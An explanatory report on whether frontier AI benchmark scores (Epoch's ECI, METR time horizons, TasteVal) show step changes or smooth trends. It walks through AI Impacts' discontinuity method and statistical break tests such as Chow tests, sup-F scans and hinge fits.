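# Step changes and smooth trends in the record of frontier AI benchmark scores

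## What counts as a step change in a benchmark record?

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers usually report the share of tasks a model gets right. AI companies publish these scores when they release a model, and outside groups often rerun the tests. The best scores, arranged by date, form a record of what frontier models, the best-performing models available at a given time, could do.

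Some people see jumps in frontier AI benchmark scores with OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, the first reasoning models (which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer) in late 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Others pool results from many models and tests and see a fairly smooth line. The disagreement bears on forecasts of "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, which some researchers expect to be sudden and others gradual. It is hard to settle, partly because "jump" can mean several different things.

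A single benchmark makes a poor long-run record because its scores have a ceiling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, when the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Equal percentage-point gains also may not represent equal progress, so a rise from 50% to 60% may differ from a rise from 85% to 95%. Two widely used measures are designed to reduce these problems.

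The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single number for each model, which Epoch AI computes from scores on 41 benchmarks. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. Epoch estimates how hard the benchmarks are relative to each other from the models that have scores on several of them, using statistical methods from school examinations, and rates a model higher for doing well on the harder ones. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's announcement, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, sets the scale at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) and 150 for GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025). On this scale GPT-4 scores about 126, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130.

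METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures their ability in units of time, which are easier to interpret. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and find out how long each one takes a skilled person. They then test a model on tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need far less time. Horizons have grown by doublings, so charts usually show them on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples and steady doubling makes a straight line.

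### Steps, slopes and outliers

On a hypothetical index, the best model's score starts at 100 and rises by 10 points a year. The table shows five years of this old trend alongside three departures from it.

| Year | Old trend | Step change | Slope change | Outlier (score of the newest model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
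| 3 | 130 | 145 | 140 | 145 |
| 4 | 140 | 155 | 160 | 140 |
| 5 | 150 | 165 | 180 | 150 |

In the step change, a release in year 3 lands 15 points above the line. Progress then goes on at 10 points a year, and every later model stays 15 points higher than the old trend would have put it. (Progress after a step could also be faster or slower; what makes it a step is the sudden rise.)

In the slope change, no single release stands out much. From year 2 the index gains 20 points a year, so it is 10 points above the old trend in year 3 and 30 points above it in year 5. The gap keeps widening, so it eventually exceeds the gain from a step of any size.

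In the outlier case, one model scores 145 and later models score 140 and 150, in line with the old trend. On a chart of only record-setting models, this looks like a leap and then a plateau, because no model beats 145 until year 5.

In year 3, the step change and the outlier have the same score, so nobody can tell them apart on release day. Distinguishing them takes scores from at least one more good model, preferably several.

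Older technologies have also had step changes and slope changes. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, looked for examples in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020). The land speed record is nearly a pure slope change. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, its growth went from 1.8 miles per hour each year to 164, yet no single record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole history. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, had a step and a slope change together. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest working temperature from around 30 kelvin to over 90, and the pace of improvement went from 0.41 kelvin a year to 5.7.

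The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 is the closest example of an outlier. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), an account of the AI Impacts findings, puts the ship's weight at about five times that of any earlier ship. The *Great Eastern*'s owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years, and on many measures apparently nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

### Years of progress at once

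To compare ships with bridges and explosives, AI Impacts needed a common unit, and it chose years. The size of a discontinuity, its word for abrupt progress far beyond the earlier trend, is the number of years by which a development came early:

> discontinuity in years = (new record − last record) ÷ past rate per year − years since the last record

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a field that has been gaining two units a year, with a record of 600 units set five years ago. A new development reaches 800. At that rate, the extra 200 units are worth 100 years of progress, and subtracting the five years that have passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years. In year 3 of the table above, the formula gives 1.5 years for both the step change and the outlier, and one year for the slope change. Because the formula subtracts the waiting time, a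 field that stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress in a day has no discontinuity.

The metric has to be chosen before any of this arithmetic, and the choice can determine whether there is a step change. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts could not show that they made explosions any cheaper. The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words, which made it much faster than a ship for a short message but slower for one longer than about 1,400 words.

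AI Impacts treats the past trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the scores. A researcher picks the stretch of history that seems to belong together and takes the average rate between its first and last points, without fitting a line. When progress speeds up, the researchers normally wait for a third point before starting a new, faster trend, so that one surprising record does not immediately reset expectations.

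The size of a jump can depend heavily on the curve used for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships. But warship sizes had been closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a finite date, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

A discontinuity of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate, and one of 100 years or more as large. A researcher then judges whether the development clearly broke with an established trend or whether the earlier data were too sparse or uneven for a miss of this size to be surprising. Only the clear breaks are labeled "robust". AI Impacts acknowledges that this last step is a matter of judgment.

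### A worked case: flying the Atlantic in 1919

Until 1919, ships held every speed record for crossing the Atlantic. For the steamship era, AI Impacts used the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the passenger liner with the fastest crossing in regular service. Shipping companies wanted the title, so the records are frequent and probably close to complete. The last record before the First World War belonged to Cunard's *Mauretania*, which averaged 26.06 knots in 1909. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber nonstop from Newfoundland to Ireland at 106 knots. AI Impacts measures this as a discontinuity of 351 years.

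The liner speeds are enough to recalculate the published figure. Cunard's *Britannia* crossed at 10.98 knots in 1841, and by the *Mauretania*'s voyage in 1909 the record had risen by about 15 knots, or 0.222 knots a year. The flight added 80 knots, which is 360 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the ten years between 1909 and the flight leaves 350, within a year of the published figure.

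These figures assume a linear trend. An exponential trend through the same two liners rises about 1.3% a year, and by that trend the flight came only about 100 years early, on the border between moderate and large. On either trend, the flight was far ahead of the progress expected from ships.

Aeroplanes themselves had improved gradually. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the *Mauretania*. Had it been able to cross the ocean, it would have beaten the trend in ship speeds by about six years, too little to count as a step. Aeroplanes got faster every year, but none could compete for the record until one could fly some 1,600 miles nonstop. When one did, sixteen years of speed gains showed up in the record in a single day. The pace also changed. By 1938 the record was 174 knots, a gain of about 3.6 knots a year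 since that flight, so the case is both a step and a slope change.

### What AI Impacts counted

Grace covers 37 technological trends (38 in her summary and in AI Impacts' own tables). Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities. Besides the flight, they are the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the Paris Gun that Germany used in 1918, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental ballistic missile and the superconductor of 1987. Five more events produced moderate, robust discontinuities. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the trend, often a hundred, but the earlier records were so unclear that Grace did not find these events remarkable.

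AI Impacts also counts discontinuities trend by trend. One event can upset several trends, which is how 63 events produced 88 discontinuities.

| Size and quality | Discontinuities found | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| 10 years or more, robust | 20 | 16 |
| 100 years or more, robust | 14 | 12 |

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had a large robust discontinuity somewhere in their history. The share among technologies in general is very probably lower, because AI Impacts did not choose its trends at random. It collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, and then worked on those it could find data for. AI Impacts therefore offers its figures as an upper bound on how common discontinuities are in similar technologies. The bound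 is loose because the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period. Grace also reports that they found many discontinuities in places where they were not particularly looking.

Two patterns in the tally matter for AI. The 16 trends that concerned some feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22, so narrow measures seem to jump more than broad ones. Discontinuities also tend to coincide with changes in the pace of progress. Of the 15 trends that had a sharp change of pace, 14 had at least one that coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

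### Why ten years is the wrong bar for AI

Two of the trends were about AI, and neither reached the ten-year threshold. Ratings of the best chess programs rose so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a point in 2008, four years ahead of trend, stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, was a few years ahead of trend, but AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contests to compare it with.

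Ten years ahead of trend is a reasonable bar for ships and buildings. Their records move slowly and have gaps, so a record three years ahead of trend may only mean that an earlier entry is missing. When a trend is slow, even a small gain also puts a record many years ahead. AI Impacts measured Columbus's second voyage as 1,465 years ahead of trend, and attributed this to factors such as chance, a more experienced crew and his intention to reach the Americas this time.

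In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the record ECI score rose 36 points in a little over three years, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch fits one line to the record-setting models without reasoning, which rises 6 points a year, and another to the reasoning models since September 2024, which rises 14 points a year. At the faster rate, a ten-year discontinuity would require a release more than 140 points above the previous record, nearly four times the whole rise since GPT-4. Even at the slower rate, it would require a jump of more than 60 points. The threshold is also out of reach for measures that grow by doubling. If a quantity doubles every six months, ten years of progress is twenty doublings, or a factor of about a million. No AI release in this period could have met such a threshold, so the absence of a ten-year discontinuity is not evidence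 that progress was smooth.

AI Impacts would not assess whether GPT-4 was a step change. Its method requires at least two earlier points, and Epoch regards GPT-4 as the first true frontier model in its standard dataset.

The threshold for a step change in this record has to be measured in months of progress. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, Epoch's trend lines for models with and without reasoning were about 4.7 points apart, or roughly nine months of progress at the older rate. But record-setting models also stray from their own trend line. Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, scored about 2.7 points below the line for models without reasoning, and GPT-4.5, released a year later, scored about 2 points above it. Formal tests for a break in a trend have to weigh a gap like the one in 2024 against this ordinary scatter.

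## How is a break in the trend tested for, and what have the tests found?

Every test for a break fits the same scores in two ways, once with a single trend, usually a straight line, for the whole period, and once with a trend that can change at some point. The second has more adjustable numbers, so it fits at least as well even when nothing has changed. The tests differ in how they determine whether the improvement is larger than ordinary scatter would produce.

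A close fit to one line doesn't rule out a break. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which offers a competing account of METR's data, reports an R² of 0.98 for METR's straight line through the logarithms of its time horizons. R² is the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for. When scores have risen a long way, most of the variation comes from the rise itself, and a straight line accounts for most of that even if the pace changed halfway.

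### One line or two: the Chow test

The simplest test is the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow. It suits cases where the researcher already knows how to divide the scores, for example into those before and after a given date.

1. Fit one straight line to all *n* scores. Square the distance of each score from the line and add up the squares. Call the total S₁.
2. Fit a separate line to each group and add up the squares in the same way. Call this total S₂.
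3. Compare the two totals:

> F = [(S₁ − S₂) ÷ 2] ÷ [S₂ ÷ (n − 4)]

The left-hand bracket is the improvement in fit for each extra adjustable number. Two lines need four numbers (a height and a slope each) and one line needs two, so there are two extra. The right-hand bracket measures the scatter that remains. Without a break, the two brackets are usually similar in size and F is close to 1.

The test can be run by hand on the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026. They include 10 record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and 13 with it, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The squared errors total about 292 with one line through all 23 scores and about 48 with Epoch's two lines. F is (244 ÷ 2) ÷ (48 ÷ 19), or about 48. If one line were the right description, F would exceed 3.5 only about 5% of the time with this many scores.

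So a single straight line fits these models badly. The test doesn't distinguish a break from a smooth curve that steepens over time, because either would fit better than a straight line. The threshold of 3.5 assumes that somebody chose the two groups before seeing the scores and that one model's distance from the line has no bearing on the next model's, but neither is true here.

### The step of September 2024

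A split fit also gives the size of the step, because it has two separate lines. Epoch's two lines had the following values on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini.

| 12 September 2024 | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the line (ECI) | 132.6 | 137.3 |
| 90% prediction interval | 127.3 to 137.7 | 133.3 to 140.6 |
| Slope (points a year) | 6.4 | 14.2 |

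The gap is 4.7 points, which at 6.4 points a year is about nine months of progress.

A prediction interval is the range in which the next record-setting model should land nine times out of ten. Epoch calculates it by redrawing the ECI scores 500 times to reflect their uncertainty, refitting the line each time and allowing for the usual scatter of models around it. The two intervals overlap between 133.3 and 137.7, and both of the new models landed there, o1-mini at 136.6 and o1-preview at 135.8. Neither score was out of reach for the older trend. The first that was came in December, when o1 scored 142.7 against an upper limit of about 139.2. (These limits come from hindsight, because the older line includes models released as late as February 2025.)

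The overlap is weaker evidence against a step than it may seem, because each interval covers where a single release might fall, and ten or 13 releases together determine the height of a line much more precisely. Scores can also be compared directly, without fitting a line. Twelve days after o1-mini, Google released a new version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which set the record for models without reasoning at 132.7, about four points below o1-mini.

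### Searching for the date: TasteVal

Often nobody knows in advance when a trend changed. Running a Chow test at the date that looks most likely on a chart is misleading, because even a series with no break has some date at which a split looks best. The usual remedy is to test every date and adjust the result to account for the search.

The researcher calculates F at each candidate date and keeps the largest value, known as the sup-F. To find out how large the sup-F gets by chance, the researcher shuffles the scores' deviations from the single line and adds them back to it, which produces an artificial series with realistic scatter and no break. The researcher scans a few thousand such series in the same way, and the p-value is the share whose sup-F is at least as large as the real one.

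In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran this scan on a benchmark of "research taste", which they define as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark gives every model the same problems, so it measures only the experimental part. The model under test proposes experiments on eight AI research problems, and a second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each model makes six attempts per problem, with 40 hours on one graphics chip for each attempt. Human experts worked under the same limits, and the best attempt on each problem sets the standard.

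Jaffe and Sherburn scored the same runs in two ways. The compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed, so a model with a multiplier of 2 took half as long as the expert. The performance multiplier is the model's final score, regardless of speed, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the expert's result gets 1. They fitted lines to the logarithm of each multiplier for 17 frontier models, from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

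| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Sup-F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| Date of the sup-F | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time | 14.0 months before, 3.0 after | 14.6 months throughout |

The date, 11 December 2025, is when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The break is clear for the compute multiplier, where fitting two lines instead of one raises R² from 0.82 to 0.96. It is not clear for the performance multiplier. The F statistic there is 7.2 on 17 models, which would pass even a 1% test (threshold about 6.7) if the date had been chosen in advance. But the date was found by searching over possible dates, and the same search gives an F at least that large 12% of the time in series with no break. With only 17 models, a p-value of 0.12 doesn't show that the pace stayed the same either.

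Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30, while the performance multiplier rose 1.6-fold, from 0.70 to 1.14. The compute multiplier probably rose more because scores improve slowly late in a run, so a model that would finish only slightly ahead of the expert can match the expert's final score many hours earlier. The trend in experimental taste therefore broke in December 2025 if taste means efficiency, but there is no good evidence of a break if taste means the quality of the final result.

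Even the clear break has an uncertain date. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their problems and runs 1,000 times, the scan placed the break at GPT-5.2 in 48% of the draws and at GPT-5.4, released three months later, in 20%. The estimate of the faster pace was more stable, with a median doubling time between 2.5 and 3.0 months under every variation they tried, including a hinge fit, which allows no step. The evidence for a break was weakest when they left out the two newest models. The break was then significant in 82% of draws, compared with at least 91% under the other variations.

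### Hinge fits and the break of April 2024

A hinge fit forces the two lines to meet:

> score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here *t* is time and τ is the breakpoint. Before τ the last term is zero and the slope is *b*. Afterwards the slope is *b* + *c*. A computer tries many values of τ and keeps the one that leaves the smallest total of squared distances, S. To decide whether the hinge is worth its extra numbers, researchers often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each of the *k* adjustable numbers:

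> BIC = n × ln(S ÷ n) + k × ln(n)

The model with the lower value is preferred. A straight line has a *k* of 2, and a hinge has a *k* of 4 because its breakpoint counts as a parameter. A related measure, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), uses a penalty of 2*k*, which is lighter for all but the smallest samples.

Epoch AI applied this method to an extended ECI that ran from December 2021 to December 2025. The record series, which includes only models that beat all their predecessors, had 17 data points. The best of 5,000 candidate break dates was 8 April 2024. The record rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast. The hinge had a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4 for the straight line, which favours the hinge by a factor of about six. On AIC the factor is 13.5. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the hinge had the better AIC in 90% of the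 samples and the better BIC in about 80%.

This is fairly good evidence of a faster pace, though the published AIC values imply that the straight line already had an R² of about 0.94, compared with 0.965 for the hinge. The timing is much less certain. Epoch's 90% interval for the breakpoint spans 17 months, from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, yet it ends before the first reasoning models came out.

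A breakpoint that early is partly what a hinge fit would produce if there had been a step in September 2024. A hinge has to bend where its two lines meet, so a step followed by a steeper slope pulls the breakpoint back towards the point where the lines before and after the step would cross, months before the release that caused the step. Epoch's two lines from September 2026 are 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, and their slopes differ by 7.8 points a year, so they cross 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024.

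But progress may also have sped up before the reasoning models. Epoch's older line fits its ten models poorly. GPT-4 is about three points above it, the next five are below it and the last four are above it again, as happens when a straight line is fitted to a trend that bends. Without GPT-4, the line rises nearly 11 points a year instead of 6.4. The step in September 2024 barely changes, at about 4.9 points, but at the faster rate it equals between five and six months of progress rather than nine. The slope then increases by about a third instead of more than doubling.

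The date of the break is just as unsettled for METR's time horizons. Epoch's hinge fit dates an acceleration of about 40% to October 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared. A post on the forum LessWrong, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, dates the change to February or March 2024. The post also notes that several models on the faster trend did not use chain-of-thought reasoning.

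### How often a hinge fit finds a break that isn't there

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the statistical method behind the ECI and asked whether it could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. Nobody knows the true answer for real data, so they tested the method on simulated data, where the answer was known.

In each simulation, models improve at a steady rate until a chosen date and then faster, for example at twice that rate. The benchmarks get harder at a steady rate. Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, with noise added to its ability. Ho and colleagues then estimated the models' abilities from the benchmark scores alone and fitted a hinge to the frontier models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope was at least a set multiple of the earlier one.

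With moderate noise and every model speeding up, the method detected a doubling of the pace two to three months after it began. Noise mattered most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

On average, the method found an acceleration in 38% of the worlds that had none, and the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds that one had happened by only about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.38). Ho and colleagues call the method "fairly *ad hoc*" and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need other evidence.

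On the real record, Ho and colleagues' method put the breakpoint in April 2024, although their chart caption gives March. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. On their scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap that would take three years to cover at the older pace and a year and a half at the newer one. The newer slope is 1.95 times the older, just short of the twofold increase they had set as their threshold, so by their own rule they did not detect an acceleration. Epoch's breakpoint of 8 April agrees with theirs, but this adds little evidence because both analyses use Epoch's collection of benchmark results and much the same models.

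### Predicting scores the curve hasn't seen

Another way to handle flexible curves is to test how well they forecast. A curve with too many adjustable parameters fits the noise in past scores, which makes its predictions less accurate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves this way on four measures of capability.

Two of the measures were the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch built the other two from answers to individual questions, using a formula common in school testing. The formula gives the chance of a right answer as σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong from weak models, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. One of these two measures combines several mathematics benchmarks. The other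 uses WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

The eight curves, from the slowest implied growth to the fastest, were these:

| Curve | Formula, with *t* in years | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Split fit | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A step, a slope change or both |
| Piecewise line | A single line, or a hinge if BIC favours it | At most one slope change |
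| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Gains that grow by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at a finite date |

For the time horizons, which are already logarithms, an exponential means doublings that come faster and faster.

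Epoch tested the curves by expanding-window validation. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, predicted later scores, then added one more observation to the early part and repeated the process. The first fitting window ended in June 2024 for the ECI, January 2024 for METR's horizons, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. Epoch measured the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) at several distances past the end of each window, and chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on scores within the first six months.

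To check that the result didn't depend on how it prepared the data, Epoch ran everything in four versions:

- only the models that set a record on release
- only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- a daily series that holds the current record until the next one
- a daily series that rises in a straight line from one record to the next, so that a burst of releases doesn't look like faster progress

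The main conclusions were the same in all four.

Epoch found strong evidence on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index that progress since 2023 had been faster than a single line would predict. Across those measures, the best forecasts came from the split fit, which has a one-off jump for reasoning models and then a trend two to three times as steep. On WeirdML V2, the single line did better.

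Epoch repeated its rankings with individual observations or short stretches of data left out, to see which curves could plausibly have come first instead of the split fit. On any one measure, several of the smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the study makes a much stronger case for acceleration than for a sudden break. Ho and colleagues also report that a straight-line forecast of the frontier made at the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, would have only slightly underestimated the following year's progress, which further weakens the case for a break.

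The split fit also had an advantage that validation can't remove. Each forecast used only earlier scores, but Epoch chose the eight curves after seeing the whole record and after its own hinge fit had found an acceleration in 2024. The division between the two groups is also less clean than their labels suggest. Epoch notes that companies began using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and long written reasoning within the same few months, and the split fit can't separate the effects of these changes.

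The WeirdML V2 result has two possible explanations. One is that the acceleration is real but did not extend to this kind of task. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on work under such tight limits. The other is low statistical power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real break. WeirdML V2 has only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models, which is very little for establishing the earlier trend.

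Epoch also warns that the three measures that show an acceleration are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Companies have targeted both fields, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

### Few scores, related scores and uncertain scores

All these tests rest on very few observations. Epoch's hinge fit estimated four numbers from 17 models, and the TasteVal scan also had 17. The observations aren't independent either. Ten of the 13 reasoning models on Epoch's September 2026 line are from OpenAI, and some are closely related, such as o3 and o3-pro or GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. If one is above the trend, the other probably is too. The resulting runs of high or low scores are mistaken for breaks more often than the standard thresholds assume. The artificial series in TasteVal don't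 correct for this, because reshuffling the scatter at random breaks up such runs.

The scores are uncertain as well. In Epoch's December 2025 data, the 90% interval for GPT-4 ran from 114.6 to 132.7, a range equal to more than two years of progress at the older rate, yet the hinge fit treated the central score of 125.8 as exact. Epoch's resampling of models did not vary the scores. METR's horizons also depend on the curve fitted to each model's success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) fits new statistical models to METR's results on 228 software tasks, and a different choice of statistical model can change the horizons to which others fit trends. Epoch's copy of METR's results from late 2025 gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225.

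The ECI and the time horizons both show progress speeding up in 2024, but they aren't independent evidence. They cover many of the same models, and Ho and colleagues found that their capability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The ECI scale also depends partly on modelling choices. If equal steps on it don't represent equal gains in ability, stretching its upper end could turn a steady trend into an accelerating one. This problem affects the September 2024 step less when the step is expressed in months, because stretching the scale around 130 points would enlarge the step and the yearly rate by about the same proportion.

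Later releases won't do much to settle how large that step was. They add points to the reasoning line, but Epoch's list of models without reasoning ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so the older line will always be based on the same ten records. Running those ten models on more benchmarks could still narrow the uncertainty in their scores.

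## Does the answer depend on which models are counted and how finely time is divided?

Both choices matter, and they can make a step change look like a slope change or hide it. Most tests for a break use only the models that set records. The record scores rise in steps over time, and would do so even if the progress behind the releases were perfectly smooth.

### Why a smooth trend makes a staircase

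The record stays the same between model releases. Suppose capability rises steadily by 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for reasoning models. The record then rises 3.5 points at a time if a new model comes out every three months, and 1.2 points at a time if one comes out every month.

Real scores also scatter around the trend, partly because some models turn out better than others and partly because benchmarks are imperfect measures. The record-setting models in Epoch's data are typically about 1.6 points from their trend lines. The table below shows a hypothetical year with the same steady trend and scatter of up to 2 points. The last two columns give the record if companies release a model every month and if they release only the models from months 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12. A dash means the new model set no record.

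| Month | Trend | Scatter | Score | Record, monthly releases | Record, quarterly releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 101.2 | −1 | 100.2 | 100.2 | |
| 2 | 102.3 | +1 | 103.3 | 103.3 | |
| 3 | 103.5 | +2 | 105.5 | 105.5 | 105.5 |
| 4 | 104.7 | −2 | 102.7 | – | |
| 5 | 105.8 | +2 | 107.8 | 107.8 | |
| 6 | 107.0 | −2 | 105.0 | – | – |
| 7 | 108.2 | +1 | 109.2 | 109.2 | |
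| 8 | 109.3 | −1 | 108.3 | – | |
| 9 | 110.5 | +1 | 111.5 | 111.5 | 111.5 |
| 10 | 111.7 | +2 | 113.7 | 113.7 | |
| 11 | 112.8 | 0 | 112.8 | – | |
| 12 | 114.0 | −1 | 113.0 | – | 113.0 |

With quarterly releases, the record rises 5.5 points, then not at all, then 6.0 points, then 1.5. Someone who saw only those five models could report two jumps with a stall between them, although the underlying pace never changed. With monthly releases, no rise is larger than about 3 points. The month 12 model sets a record in the quarterly series but not in the monthly one, where a model released two months earlier had a higher score by luck.

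Luck also lifts a record series above the trend. In the monthly series, scatter averages +1 for the eight record-setters and −1.2 for the other five models. More releases mean more chances of a lucky score. If three equally able models come out together and their scores scatter by 1.6 points, the highest score will average about 1.4 points above their true level. So progress will seem to speed up for a while when the industry starts releasing models more often, even if the models improve at the same pace as before.

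### Record-setters against all releases

Epoch AI's September 2026 table lists 230 models from February 2023 to August 2026. It flags 23 as record-setters, with separate records for models with and without reasoning. A single series for all models has only 18, because the last five record-setters without reasoning, including GPT-4.5, scored below a reasoning model that was already out. OpenAI made 13 of the 18, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two.

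The alternative is the pooled scatter, in which every release counts.

| Year of release | Models | Lowest score | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 | 54.3 | 102.8 | 126.2 |
| 2024 | 62 | 87.3 | 120.0 | 142.7 |
| 2025 | 60 | 127.7 | 142.0 | 155.1 |
| 2026 (to 13 August) | 58 | 142.4 | 151.9 | 162.5 |

A straight line through the scores of all 230 models rises about 18 points a year, while the record rose about 11 points a year. Most of the difference comes from the lowest-scoring models. In 2023, 20 of the 50 models scored below 100, compared with five of 62 in 2024 and none since.

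Some of this is real progress among small models. Meta's LLaMA-7B, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 96 in February 2023, and its Llama 3-8B scored 116 in April 2024. Over roughly the same period the record rose by less than 2 points. But the mix of models also changed. Many of the early models in the table have 13 billion parameters or fewer, but from 2025 onwards no model whose name gives its size is that small.

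Because the mix of models changes, the pooled scatter follows a different pattern from the record series. A line through the 112 models of 2023 and 2024 rises about 17 points a year. A line through the 118 models since then starts about 7.5 points above where the first ends and rises about 12 points a year. The pooled scatter thus has a step around the start of 2025, followed by slower progress. In the record series, progress instead speeds up from 6 points a year to 14 in Epoch's two-line fit. A pooled line describes the typical release, so it can flatten while the best models improve faster.

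The pooled scatter also hides the September 2024 step. The 12 models of that month averaged 119.6, about 4 points lower than the six models of July, even though the frontier had moved up. The September models included OpenAI's first reasoning models, but also six small coding models from Alibaba, which scored between 87 and 119.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have a milder effect. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. The previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. If open models always trailed by the same amount and made up the same share of releases, they would lower a pooled line without changing its slope. A growing lag flattens the line. According to Epoch AI, Chinese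 models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, so a pooled line partly reflects how quickly the trailing models are catching up.

### Models missing from the record

A record series can also depend on a single entry. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day in September 2024, but only o1-mini is in the record series, because it scored 0.9 points higher. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score, since Epoch's 90% intervals are 133.0 to 138.0 for o1-mini and 132.2 to 139.3 for o1-preview.

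If neither model had been tested, the record would have risen slowly from 130.0 in June 2024 to 132.7, 134.3 and 135.2, each time through a model without reasoning. Then, on 17 December, six days after the previous record, o1 would have raised it by 7.5 points. Leaving out the two models makes the jump much sharper and moves it three months later.

METR warns that its regularly updated chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, isn't a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If a missing model would have set a record, the gain shown for the next record-setter includes the missing model's gain.

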